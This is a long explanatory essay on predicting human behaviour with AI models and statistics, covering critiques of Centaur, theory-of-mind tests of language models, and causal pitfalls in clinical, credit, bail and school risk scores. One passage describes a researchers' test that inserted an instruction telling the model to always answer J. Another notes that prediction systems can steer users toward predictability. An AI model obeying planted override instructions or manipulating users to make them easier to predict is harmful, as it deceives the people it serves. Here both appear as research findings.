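Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, let Centaur play this game by feeding its own choices back into the transcript. It adapted only weakly to the reversal and in some runs stayed with the same machine to the end. Llama predicted individual choices less accurately but adapted more normally when it played alone. The study used a simple learning model, rather than real people, as the standard of comparison.

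Namazova and colleagues did use human data for a second gambling task, in which players get either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six, because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had run the same task and found that Centaur earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Both findings may be correct, because a player can explore as much as people do overall without exploring more when more choices are left.

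Centaur did worst on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. The player has to work out from feedback whether to sort by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur both kept using old rules and abandoned correct ones much more often than people do.

The second objection, from Bowers and colleagues, is that Centaur produces "wildly implausible behaviour" after simple changes to an experiment or in response to absurd instructions. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* gives two examples, short-term memory and reaction times, where Centaur differed considerably from people. People can repeat only about seven digits after hearing them once, whereas a language model still has the digits in its input when it answers. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found that even small language models can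 repeat more than 50, although it did not test Centaur.

More training data might teach Centaur to forget the eighth digit, but Orr, Cranford and colleagues argue in *Not Even Wrong* (2025) that this flexibility is the problem. No established theory of the mind allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. But Orr and colleagues think one could train Centaur to reproduce either pattern, or nearly any other regular behaviour, human or not.

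Binz and colleagues had tried to show that Centaur fits human behavior in particular, using a study in which people predicted the moves of either another person or an artificial player. Centaur was right about human moves 64% of the time and about artificial ones 35% of the time, and the people in the original study had also done better with human moves. This shows that the finished model fits human behavior better than artificial behavior, but it doesn't answer Orr and colleagues, whose argument concerns what the same training would have produced from other data.

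The third objection is that predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. Binz and colleagues partly agree, since they present Centaur as a step towards a theory and as a tool for finding one. In their main example, people choose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the rule that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. This rule predicted choices much less well than Centaur did. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted but the rule did not, and found that people sometimes preferred a product with fewer positive ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. They replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which fitted the choices as well as Centaur did.

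In this example, the formula provides the explanation, and Centaur's predictions showed where one was still needed. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) extends this idea by using automated agents to build theories from the choices of participants simulated by Centaur. According to the paper's title, such theories "can generalize to humans", and the researchers tested them on ten experiments with real people.

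### Taking away the instructions

If Centaur predicts people by working out what a task requires, it should do badly when it isn't told what the task is. Liu and Ding (2025) tested this in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, using the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one, people learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens, and press J to reject a tree or another key to plant it.

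Liu and Ding altered the transcripts in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of what each participant saw, chose and won.
- They removed everything except the key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Without instructions, Centaur still predicted people better than the psychological models on all four tasks, and better than Llama on two. When told to answer J, Centaur did not do so, and the results were the same. Given only the key presses, it still beat the psychological models on two tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as a participant's tendency to repeat or alternate answers. They add that Centaur predicted significantly better with the original text in every comparison, so it does use some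 of the text beyond those cues.

The version with only key presses is the best evidence for their conclusion, because nobody could work out from a string of letters that the task was about trees. The result from the instruction to always answer J is harder to interpret. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do, and the transcript showed that participants had not been pressing J every time. A person reading it would also stop expecting J after a few trials. The test would be cleaner if it counted only the first choice in each session, before any behaviour contradicted the instruction.

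The Centaur team did not reply when Live Science asked about these results for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study, told Live Science that four tasks are too few to refute the approach but enough "to shift the burden of proof". In BBC Science Focus' *This 'digital brain' could soon simulate ethically forbidden experiments*, Binz says that Centaur can do well in new experiments, "but there are no guarantees", so researchers have to check each case. He also says the team plans to build in known human cognitive processes, including forgetting, which would partly answer the objection about limits.

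### Small models and unfamiliar experiments

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (August 2026), Oh and Gobet examined how far such models transfer and what information they use. They trained 14 language models, ranging from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Centaur's data.

Model size hardly affected how well the models predicted new participants in familiar experiments. With enough adjustable parameters added in training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur. The eight models that Oh and Gobet could compare most directly all scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on the measure in the table above.

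Their accuracy transferred much less well to 18 experiments that were not in the training data. The same eight models scored between 0.79 and 1.03 on these, and larger ones did clearly better. Oh and Gobet also compared all 14 models with the best language model that had no training on human choices, which scored 0.87. Only three of the 14 beat it, although all of them had beaten it on experiments from the training data. So two models that predict people equally well in the experiments they were trained on can differ greatly on new ones, and the usual test on held-out participants would not reveal this.

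Next, Oh and Gobet removed parts of the transcripts in 27 experiments and calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived. With k options, guessing scores ln k, so the share retained is

R = (ln k − score with the altered text) / (ln k − score with the full text).

With two options, guessing scores 0.69. A model that scores 0.50 with the full text and 0.53 without the instructions retains 0.16/0.19, or about 84%, of its improvement over guessing.

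| What the models received | Share retained |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| No instructions | 84% |
| Vague wording in place of what people saw and won | −12% |
| Only the earlier choices and a list of permitted answers | −26% |

The 84% is consistent with Liu and Ding, since removing the instructions did little to worsen the predictions. But the models did worse than guessing when the researchers replaced details with phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", even though the layout of the text stayed the same. This is good evidence that such models don't rely only on the sequence of key presses. They depend on what the participants saw and won, which often reveals the task. For example, the instructions add little when a transcript reports how many points a leafy tree would have earned.

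A negative figure means that a model did worse than guessing, by making confident predictions that were wrong. This probably happened because the models had not been trained on text like this. A person's earlier choices usually contain a little information about the next one, so a model that used them sensibly would do at least as well as guessing. The experiment therefore shows that the models rely on the missing details, but it may understate how well they could predict without them.

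Oh and Gobet also shuffled the earlier trials. In one experiment, people repeatedly pick the odd one out of three objects, and the order of the trials carries no information. Shuffling barely changed the trained models' predictions. In another, people choose between a payment now and a payment later, and the order matters because each offer depends on the last answer. Shuffling changed the predictions in that experiment. The models' predictions therefore depended on trial order mainly where they should, though this comparison rests on only two experiments.

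Centaur has also predicted people well on tasks further from its training. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) used it to predict how programmers had answered questions in nine earlier studies, such as what a piece of code would print or how readable it was. Its predictions were closer to the programmers' answers than Llama's were. They also improved more with information about the task and depended less on earlier answers. One would expect the opposite if Centaur had learned only habits of key pressing. However, Llama is an easier comparison than the one Oh and Gobet chose, because it is the model Centaur was made from, not the best untuned model available.

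### Predicting a misinformed person

Most of Centaur's experiments are about gambling and learning, where a person's reasons are fairly simple. False-belief tests require a prediction that depends directly on what someone thinks. In the one described earlier, an object is moved while its owner is away. In another, someone finds a closed box that is labeled as shoes but contains toys, and the test-taker has to say what that person thinks is inside.

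In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass theory-of-mind tests about as well as nine-year-olds. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied with versions of the tests that keep the principle but change the right answer. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the alterations remove the character's false belief. GPT-3 passed the original tests but failed the altered ones. GPT-4 later reached human level on false-belief tests, but its training data probably included many of them.

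Ullman's alterations are now public too, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new stories on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. All four scored 100% on the classic test with a moved object. They also did much better than GPT-3 had on the altered stories, and reasoning helped. Excluding two alterations that nearly every model failed, Claude scored 100% with its reasoning switched on and 70% with it off.

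In one of those stories, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it as shoes himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself and pointed out that Jake had packed the toys. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models find answers they could already find, but more reliably, and does not give them a new way of thinking about minds.

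The two hard alterations came from the story about the moved object. In one example, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to the top of a suitcase. The flower is in plain view there, so Adu should notice it when returning. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest. Claude, R1 and Grok scored zero on all four stories with these alterations. GPT-5 got half marks on two of them and zero on the other two.

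De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because seeing why the change matters requires picturing the scene. The models may instead have been using the rule Andrews suspected in children, that people look for things where they left them. A system with that rule would pass every ordinary version and fail the one with the flower, as the models did, and the rule appears almost word for word in Claude's reasoning. But written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and a model that could reason well about beliefs but failed to account for the flower's visibility would make the same mistake.

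Later models have done well on a harder kind of test, but they still make many mistakes about nested beliefs. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), a model has to plan actions that lead others to hold certain beliefs, without talking them into it. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks, more than the human participants, although its success depended more on the context than theirs did. For some models, failing a question about a belief predicted failure on the matching task, but for GPT-5 it did not. A wrong answer to a question about Adu may therefore be weak evidence of whether a model can take account of people's beliefs when it acts.

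*Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested four models in September 2026 on questions about what one person thinks another believes. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both answered about 59% correctly, Gemini 3 Flash 58% and DeepSeek V4-Pro 46%. Another procedure, HOPTRACE, raised all four to between 70% and 73%. The models ran without extended reasoning, which had made a large difference on the altered stories, so these scores probably understate what the models can do. The gains from HOPTRACE also suggest that many errors came from how the models approached the questions.

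### What a pass or a failure is worth

A pass is stronger evidence that a system understands people's reasons when a system without that understanding would probably fail. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to have a model of people's beliefs or to rely on a shortcut, and that with a model it would pass 95% of the time. If we only rename the characters, and a system using the shortcut would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability of a model from 50% to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. If we move the flower into plain view, and a system using the shortcut would pass only 10% of the time, a pass raises it to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or 90%.

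Replacing the spaceships with magic carpets is closer to renaming the characters. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) told other language models how the spaceship task works. Without training on human choices, these models predicted people about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Centaur's success with the carpets is a reason to trust it when only the story changes, but weak evidence that it has captured how people learn.

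Failures can also mislead. If a system with a model would nearly always pass the flower test, a failure lowers the probability that the system has a model from 50% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. But if a system with a model would fail half the time, because the wording is odd or the crucial detail is easy to miss, a failure lowers the probability only to 0.50/(0.50 + 0.90), or 36%. Claude's correction about the toys is a reason to take this possibility seriously. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to use the predictions, because a system that fails on a changed task is unreliable for tasks changed in that way, whether or not it has a model.

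An employer who moved the annual bonus to September could run the same kind of test on software that forecasts resignations. The test would be informative only if people then started leaving in October. If they kept leaving in spring, software with no information about bonuses would pass it too.

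## When acting on a score needs causal knowledge

Moving a bonus is an intervention, and most institutions that score people then intervene too. A clinic phones a patient, a bank refuses a loan, or a judge keeps a defendant in jail. They need to know what their actions will change, and even a very accurate score may contain no information about that.

### One score, two explanations

Suppose half of a clinic's patients miss appointments. Of these, 30% end up in hospital within a year, compared with 10% of the rest, so the overall rate is 20%. The clinic gives each patient a score of 30% or 10%, depending on whether they miss appointments. The scores are perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.66. The clinic then starts sending reminders, and the share of patients who miss appointments falls from 50% to 10%.

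Statisticians write P(Y | X) for how often Y occurs among people for whom X is true, and P(Y | do(X)) for how often Y would occur if someone made X happen. At this clinic, P(hospital | attends) is 10%. The benefit of the reminders depends on P(hospital | do(attends)), which could be quite different.

Missing appointments may cause some of the hospitalisations, for example because doctors don't catch early warning signs. In that case, patients who attend because of a reminder face the same 10% risk as others who attend, and the hospitalisation rate falls to 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 10% = 12%. Or lack of money may cause both the missed appointments and the hospitalisations. Patients who work several jobs to pay the rent forget appointments, and they also can't afford their medicine. A reminder gets them to the clinic but doesn't help them afford the medicine, so 30% of them still end up in hospital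 and the overall rate stays at 20%.

Before the reminders, the records, calibration and AUC are the same in both cases, so testing the score on more patients from the same clinic wouldn't distinguish them. The difference appears only after the clinic sends the reminders. If money is the problem, the patients who attend now include many whose risk is still 30%. Of every 90 who attend, 17 (19%) end up in hospital, although their predicted risk was 10%.

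Liu and colleagues describe the problem using two outcomes for each person, Y(1) if the institution acts and Y(0) if it doesn't. The effect of acting is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody ever observes both. Researchers can estimate the average effect by comparing people the institution helped with similar people it didn't, but only if the records include everything that influenced both the decision to help and the outcome. This condition fails if a caseworker favours people who seem motivated and nobody records motivation.

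### High risk and large benefit

An institution can know that an action works and still choose the wrong people for it. Suppose a nurse has time to visit 100 patients at home. One group has a 60% risk of hospitalisation, which a visit lowers only to 58% because these patients are already very ill. Another group has a 30% risk, which a visit lowers to 15%. Visiting the 100 patients with the highest risk scores would prevent two hospital stays, compared with fifteen if the nurse visited 100 patients from the other group.

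Liu and colleagues accept that there can be good reasons to help the people at highest risk first, since many people think the neediest have the strongest claim. But the clinic can't tell that this choice leads to thirteen more hospital stays unless it has estimated the effect of a visit as well as the risk.

Many US cities have used the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that measures vulnerability, to allocate scarce housing to homeless people. Liu and colleagues point out that predicting who will become homeless again differs from predicting how much each level of housing support would help. After evaluations found worse outcomes for some groups, the questionnaire's developer announced that cities should phase it out.

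### Pneumonia patients with asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

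The pattern was real. Doctors considered asthma a serious danger and usually sent pneumonia patients who had it straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than pneumonia patients in general. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, people with asthma probably also notice breathing problems and seek help sooner.

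The records therefore showed a low P(death | asthma) under the care that people with asthma normally received. To decide whom to send home, a hospital needs the probability that a patient with asthma will die if sent home, P(death | asthma, do(send home)), which is much higher. If the hospital had sent these patients home because of their low predicted risk, they would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

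The researchers chose logistic regression over the neural network. They could have fixed the network's asthma problem, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what similar patterns it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have had low death rates because doctors treated them aggressively. The logistic regression had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing a single weight.

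Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, 11% of whom had died. They used a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features. It predicted slightly better than logistic regression and random forests, and anyone could inspect its curves. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care.

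A readable model makes such patterns easier to notice, but recognising this one as dangerous took medical knowledge that was not in the data. Correcting it would probably make the model look worse in testing, because the test patients with asthma had also received intensive care. A misleading pattern that looked medically plausible could go unnoticed.

### The cost of care and the need for it

The pneumonia models at least predicted the outcome that doctors cared about, whereas the score studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) predicted a proxy. American health systems used the score to select patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores qualified automatically, and doctors considered enrolling the others in the top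 45%. The study used records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

The score predicted the next year's medical costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, partly because they faced greater barriers to getting care. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

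They then trained three new models on the same kind of data to predict different outcomes. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

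All three models predicted reasonably well, but predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-scoring group. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own data on 3.7 million people. When it worked with the researchers to predict a mixture of illness and cost, the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

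This correction fixed the proxy but did not show who would benefit from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues note that identifying those patients is a causal problem, which health systems turn into a prediction problem by assuming that the sickest benefit most. The 84% measures how much more fairly the score reflected illness and does not measure any improvement in patients' health.

The cost score and the asthma rule both went wrong because patients' records reflected how hospitals had treated them as well as their health. People with asthma looked healthier than they would have been without the extra care they received, and Black patients appeared to need less care because they had received too little of it.

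### Predictions that make themselves true

Acting on a score can also make it look more accurate. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it starts treating only those a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they no longer get radiotherapy, even though their tumours respond best to it.

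The upper half of the table gives invented numbers for this example, with 100 patients of each kind. In the lower half, the model helps because doctors start giving an effective drug to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack.

| | Before using the score | After |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive after six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour, alive after six months | 40 | 20 |
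| **AUC for survival** | **0.60** | **0.71** |
| High predicted risk, had a heart attack | 40 | 15 |
| Low predicted risk, had a heart attack | 10 | 10 |
| **AUC for heart attacks** | **0.70** | **0.56** |

Using the radiotherapy model leads to 20 more deaths, yet its AUC goes up. Using the heart model prevents 25 heart attacks, which lowers its AUC because the two groups now have more similar outcomes. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep the harmful model and might withdraw the useful one.

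Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this happens in the simple case where the score uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. A rise in the AUC can mean harm or benefit, depending on which they did. If the hospital had never offered radiotherapy, giving it only to patients with a better outlook could also raise the AUC, but by helping those patients live longer. How well the model predicted outcomes in past data doesn't affect whether using it does harm.

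They also prove that if a score is well calibrated both before and after doctors use it to choose treatments, it has made no difference to outcomes. Either the doctors treated patients as before, or the change in treatment had no effect. The theorem assumes that the patients' features stay the same and only their treatment changes, whereas the clinic's reminders change the feature itself.

The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, but doctors do withhold treatment because of bad forecasts. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, for instance, are meant to identify patients with a poor outlook so that doctors can avoid giving them treatment they expect to be futile. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how the same could happen with a scarce machine that oxygenates blood outside the body. If hospitals refused it to everyone with a predicted survival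 chance below 10%, survival among these patients could fall further, and nobody would notice if better equipment had since improved their chances.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) considers training models with less weight on outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. This could slow the feedback, but if doctors always withdraw treatment from a certain kind of patient, the training data will contain no uninfluenced outcomes for those patients.

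Real monitoring data can be equally hard to interpret. In a 2021 test, the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. In the preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues note that poor results like these can come from a bad model, but also from a useful one whose alerts led staff to prevent the outcome. The much better AUCs that researchers reported in 2026 for the second version therefore don't show whether fewer patients died. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the score to a random selection of doctors and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients.

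### Learning about people or steering them

A prediction that influences its own target is called performative. That influence can make the prediction false. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a forecast of the fastest driving route, which becomes wrong when so many drivers follow it that the road gets congested.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would necessarily invalidate themselves. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this isn't inevitable. If R(ŷ) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the prediction ŷ, a correct prediction satisfies

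ŷ = R(ŷ).

For outcomes between 0 and 1, such a prediction always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump.

Suppose a bank charges higher interest when it predicts a higher risk of default, and higher payments push more borrowers into default. If the default rate is 10% plus half the predicted risk, then when the bank predicts 10%, 15% of borrowers default. The bank retrains its model and predicts 15%, but now 17.5% default. After more rounds, the prediction settles at 20% and matches the actual default rate. Half of the defaults come from the bank's pricing, but nothing in the new data would lead the bank to question its model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable points to echo chambers.

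A system can predict people well by learning how they behave or by steering them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. A video platform can learn what its users like, or keep showing them the same kind of video until they watch little else. A chatbot that wrongly treats a user as distrustful might make them distrustful. High accuracy in use is therefore weaker evidence that a system understands people than the same accuracy on data it couldn't influence. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that one can always find accurate predictions efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence events, but also shows that these predictions are often undesirable.

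People can also respond to a score by changing the features it uses. SCHUFA's new score penalises frequent inquiries from online shops, so a consumer can gain up to 99 points by no longer buying on account. This makes the consumer a safer borrower if such purchases lead people into debts they can't pay. If the purchases are only a sign that money is short, the score improves but the risk stays the same. Similarly, reminders may increase attendance at a clinic without keeping anyone out of hospital.

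### When a prediction is enough

Some decisions don't require this causal knowledge. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast deciding whether to take an umbrella on a cloudy day with deciding whether to pay for a rain dance in a drought. Taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so it is enough to know how likely rain is. The rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain.

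They express the difference in a formula, where π is the payoff, X₀ the action and Y the outcome:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term on the right is the action's value if the outcome stays the same. Calculating it requires predicting the outcome, because an umbrella is worth more when it rains. The last term is the action's effect on the outcome. This is zero for carrying an umbrella, but the purpose of a rain dance is to make it rain.

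Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement for older Americans. The operation is painful and takes months to recover from, so it is futile for someone who will die soon afterwards. They used a LASSO to predict which of 98,090 patients who had the operation in 2010 would die between one and twelve months later. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the riskiest tenth. They estimated that giving the riskiest tenth's operations to eligible patients at average risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. It would also delay surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year, nearly four for each futile operation avoided.

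A prediction was enough for this calculation because the causal knowledge it depends on came from elsewhere. Doctors already know what the operation does for people who live long enough. Kleinberg and colleagues also excluded deaths in the first month, which the surgery might have caused. They checked whether the riskiest patients had worse joint problems, and so more to gain from surgery, and this did not seem to be the case.

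Using risk scores in bail decisions requires knowing how detention affects crime, but that effect is already known. Jailing defendants before trial largely prevents them from committing new crimes, so detaining those with the highest risk if released prevents the most crime. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues found in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that an algorithm's ranking could reduce every category of crime while lowering the percentage of Black and Hispanic people in jail. They concluded that judges treat irrelevant details as informative.

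This result required estimating what jailed defendants would have done if released, because no record contains that information. Whether a predicted risk can justify jailing a particular person is a separate question.

Courts use the same scores to choose people for supervised release, which can range from an ankle monitor to help from a counsellor. For this choice, courts also need to know whether supervision would help, which a risk score doesn't show. Liu and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether supervision works, and stricter monitoring can make things worse by catching more breaches of the rules. Scores can also become outdated when courts start to help defendants. Critics call scores "zombie predictions" when they overestimate risk because they are based on records from before such reforms.

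There is some evidence that using scores improves outcomes. New Jersey replaced much of its judges' discretion with a risk assessment in 2017, and pretrial detention has since fallen by 67%, although wider reforms make it hard to tell how much the scores contributed. Firmer evidence comes from a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where advising students with the help of data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, though the trial tested the whole advising programme, not just the predictions. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on algorithms in criminal justice, medicine, education and regulation, and found that each was a "free lunch". They still recommend more development and careful evaluation rather than immediate expansion.

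### The case against predictive optimization

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue for the opposite default, that predictive optimization systems should count as illegitimate unless their developers show how they avoid certain recurring flaws. Predictive optimization is their term for using machine learning to predict people's futures and basing decisions about them on the results. They argue that the flaws are hard to fix technically and cancel out the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that sellers promise. To support this argument, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and other texts. According to *AI cannot predict the future*, they also turned their seven criticisms into 27 questions that campaigners can put to developers and developers can ask themselves.

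Some of the flaws described above were easy to fix once found. Changing one weight corrected the asthma rule, and using a different target removed most of the bias in the health score. But people found these flaws only because they could inspect the rules or had unusually complete data, which is a good reason to make developers show that a system works before institutions use it. Ludwig and colleagues also want careful evaluation, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to assume before then. Scepticism seems the right default when an institution wants to change people's outcomes, because accurate predictions don't show whether its action will help. That default is less convincing for decisions like the one about joint replacement.

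### Dropout scores in Wisconsin

In 2012, Wisconsin's education department began scoring pupils in grades 5 to 8 on their chance of finishing high school on time. Counsellors used the scores to decide which new pupils to help first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the scores of about 215,000 pupils with whether they graduated on time. The scores had an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of pupils labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled moderate-risk and fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

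If the system works, a high-risk label should help prevent the outcome it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues tested this by comparing pupils just below and just above the cut-off, a predicted chance of graduating of about 75.5%. Those below it got the high-risk label, and those above it got the moderate one. The two groups were otherwise nearly the same, so a sudden difference in graduation rates at the cut-off would measure the effect of the label.

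The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.0 to 11.6. The label may have helped a good deal or not at all. Only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cut-off for this comparison, and the result may not apply to other pupils. Schools also decided for themselves how to help, and some may have had little to offer. An earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

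Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of Wisconsin's dropouts. Within a school, pupils' test scores and other recorded features were only weakly related to whether they graduated. A model that used only facts about schools and districts was slightly less accurate, but the researchers argue that helping the pupils it selected would raise graduation rates at least as much as helping those chosen using individual scores. Perdomo told the news site The Markup (2023) that this approach "provides a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The state could use it to direct money or teacher training to whole schools.

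Their argument assumes that help works about equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring worked far better for pupils who had just started missing lessons, individual data could become valuable again. They also warn against applying the result to places with very different populations, such as New York City. Even so, the study shows that a pupil's individual score can be accurate mainly because it reflects which school the pupil attends.

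### Telling the two kinds of decision apart

The formula from Kleinberg and colleagues suggests a test that an institution can apply before using a score:

1. Name the action and the outcome that the score predicts. If the action would leave the outcome unchanged, and its value for each possible outcome is known, a good prediction is enough.
2. If the action would change the outcome, find out by how much and for whom. A risk score can still rank people correctly if those at higher risk benefit more, but this needs evidence of its own.
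3. Check how institutions treated the people in the records. A prediction based on patients who received intensive care can't show what would happen to similar patients at home.

| Decision | Does the action change the predicted outcome? | Is a good risk score enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Reserving hospital beds for next year | No | Yes |
| Postponing a knee replacement because the patient may die | Hardly | Yes, if the benefits of surgery are known |
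| Jailing a defendant before trial | Yes, by largely preventing new crimes | For estimating the crime prevented, if it predicts behaviour after release |
| Putting a defendant under supervision | Perhaps | No |
| Sending a pneumonia patient home | Yes | No |
| Tutoring a pupil who may drop out | That is the aim | No |

The same score can be enough for one decision and not for another. The clinic can use its scores of 30% and 10% to plan how many hospital beds its patients will need, as long as nothing else changes. To decide whether reminders are worth paying for, it could send them to 1,000 randomly chosen patients and compare those patients with 1,000 others. If missing appointments causes the harm, about 120 patients with reminders and 200 without will be hospitalized. If lack of money causes it, about 200 in each group will be, and chance alone would produce a gap of more than 35 in about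 one such trial in twenty.

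## Judging one person by a statistical prediction

A trial can show a clinic how reminders affect patients on average. But a court that jails a defendant is deciding about one person, and even a perfectly calibrated score is wrong about some of the people it covers. The defendant can object that the court has learned only what people like him tend to do.

Philosophers test this objection on cases of statistical evidence, meaning evidence about a person based only on how common something is in a group the person belongs to.

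### Ninety-nine guilty prisoners

One hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. One stands aside, and nobody can tell which. The prosecutor picks one prisoner, Hank, at random and charges him with the attack. The chance that Hank took part is 99%. Should the court convict him?

Most philosophers who discuss the case say no. Their reason can't be that 99% is too low, because proof beyond reasonable doubt, read as a probability, means about 90 to 95%, according to *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023). The paper also discusses a civil case in which a taxi hits a woman at night and she can't make out its colour. A company called Red Taxi runs 75% of the taxis in town, and a civil claim needs a probability of only just over 50%, but it still seems unjust to make Red Taxi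 pay on that evidence alone.

Courts convict people on testimony from witnesses, who are right less than 99% of the time. Suppose a witness watched the attack and says whether each prisoner took part, and such witnesses are right 95% of the time.

| | Convict everyone in the yard | Convict those the witness accuses |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty prisoners convicted | 99 | about 94 |
| Guilty prisoners acquitted | 0 | about 5 |
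| Innocent prisoner's chance of conviction | 100% | 5% |
| Correct verdicts out of 100 | 99 | about 95 |

Convicting every prisoner produces more correct verdicts than relying on the witness, but it always convicts the innocent man, whom the witness would probably clear. The figure of 99 in 100 applies equally to every prisoner, so a court can't use it to distinguish the innocent man from the others.

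### Evidence that would be the same anyway

The philosophers David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher explain the difference by asking what would have happened if Hank were innocent. The witness would probably not have accused him, but the statistics would have been the same. The philosophers call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the claim it supports been false. The same idea explains why people say they don't know their lottery ticket has lost until they see the winning number in the newspaper, even if a misprint is as unlikely as a win.

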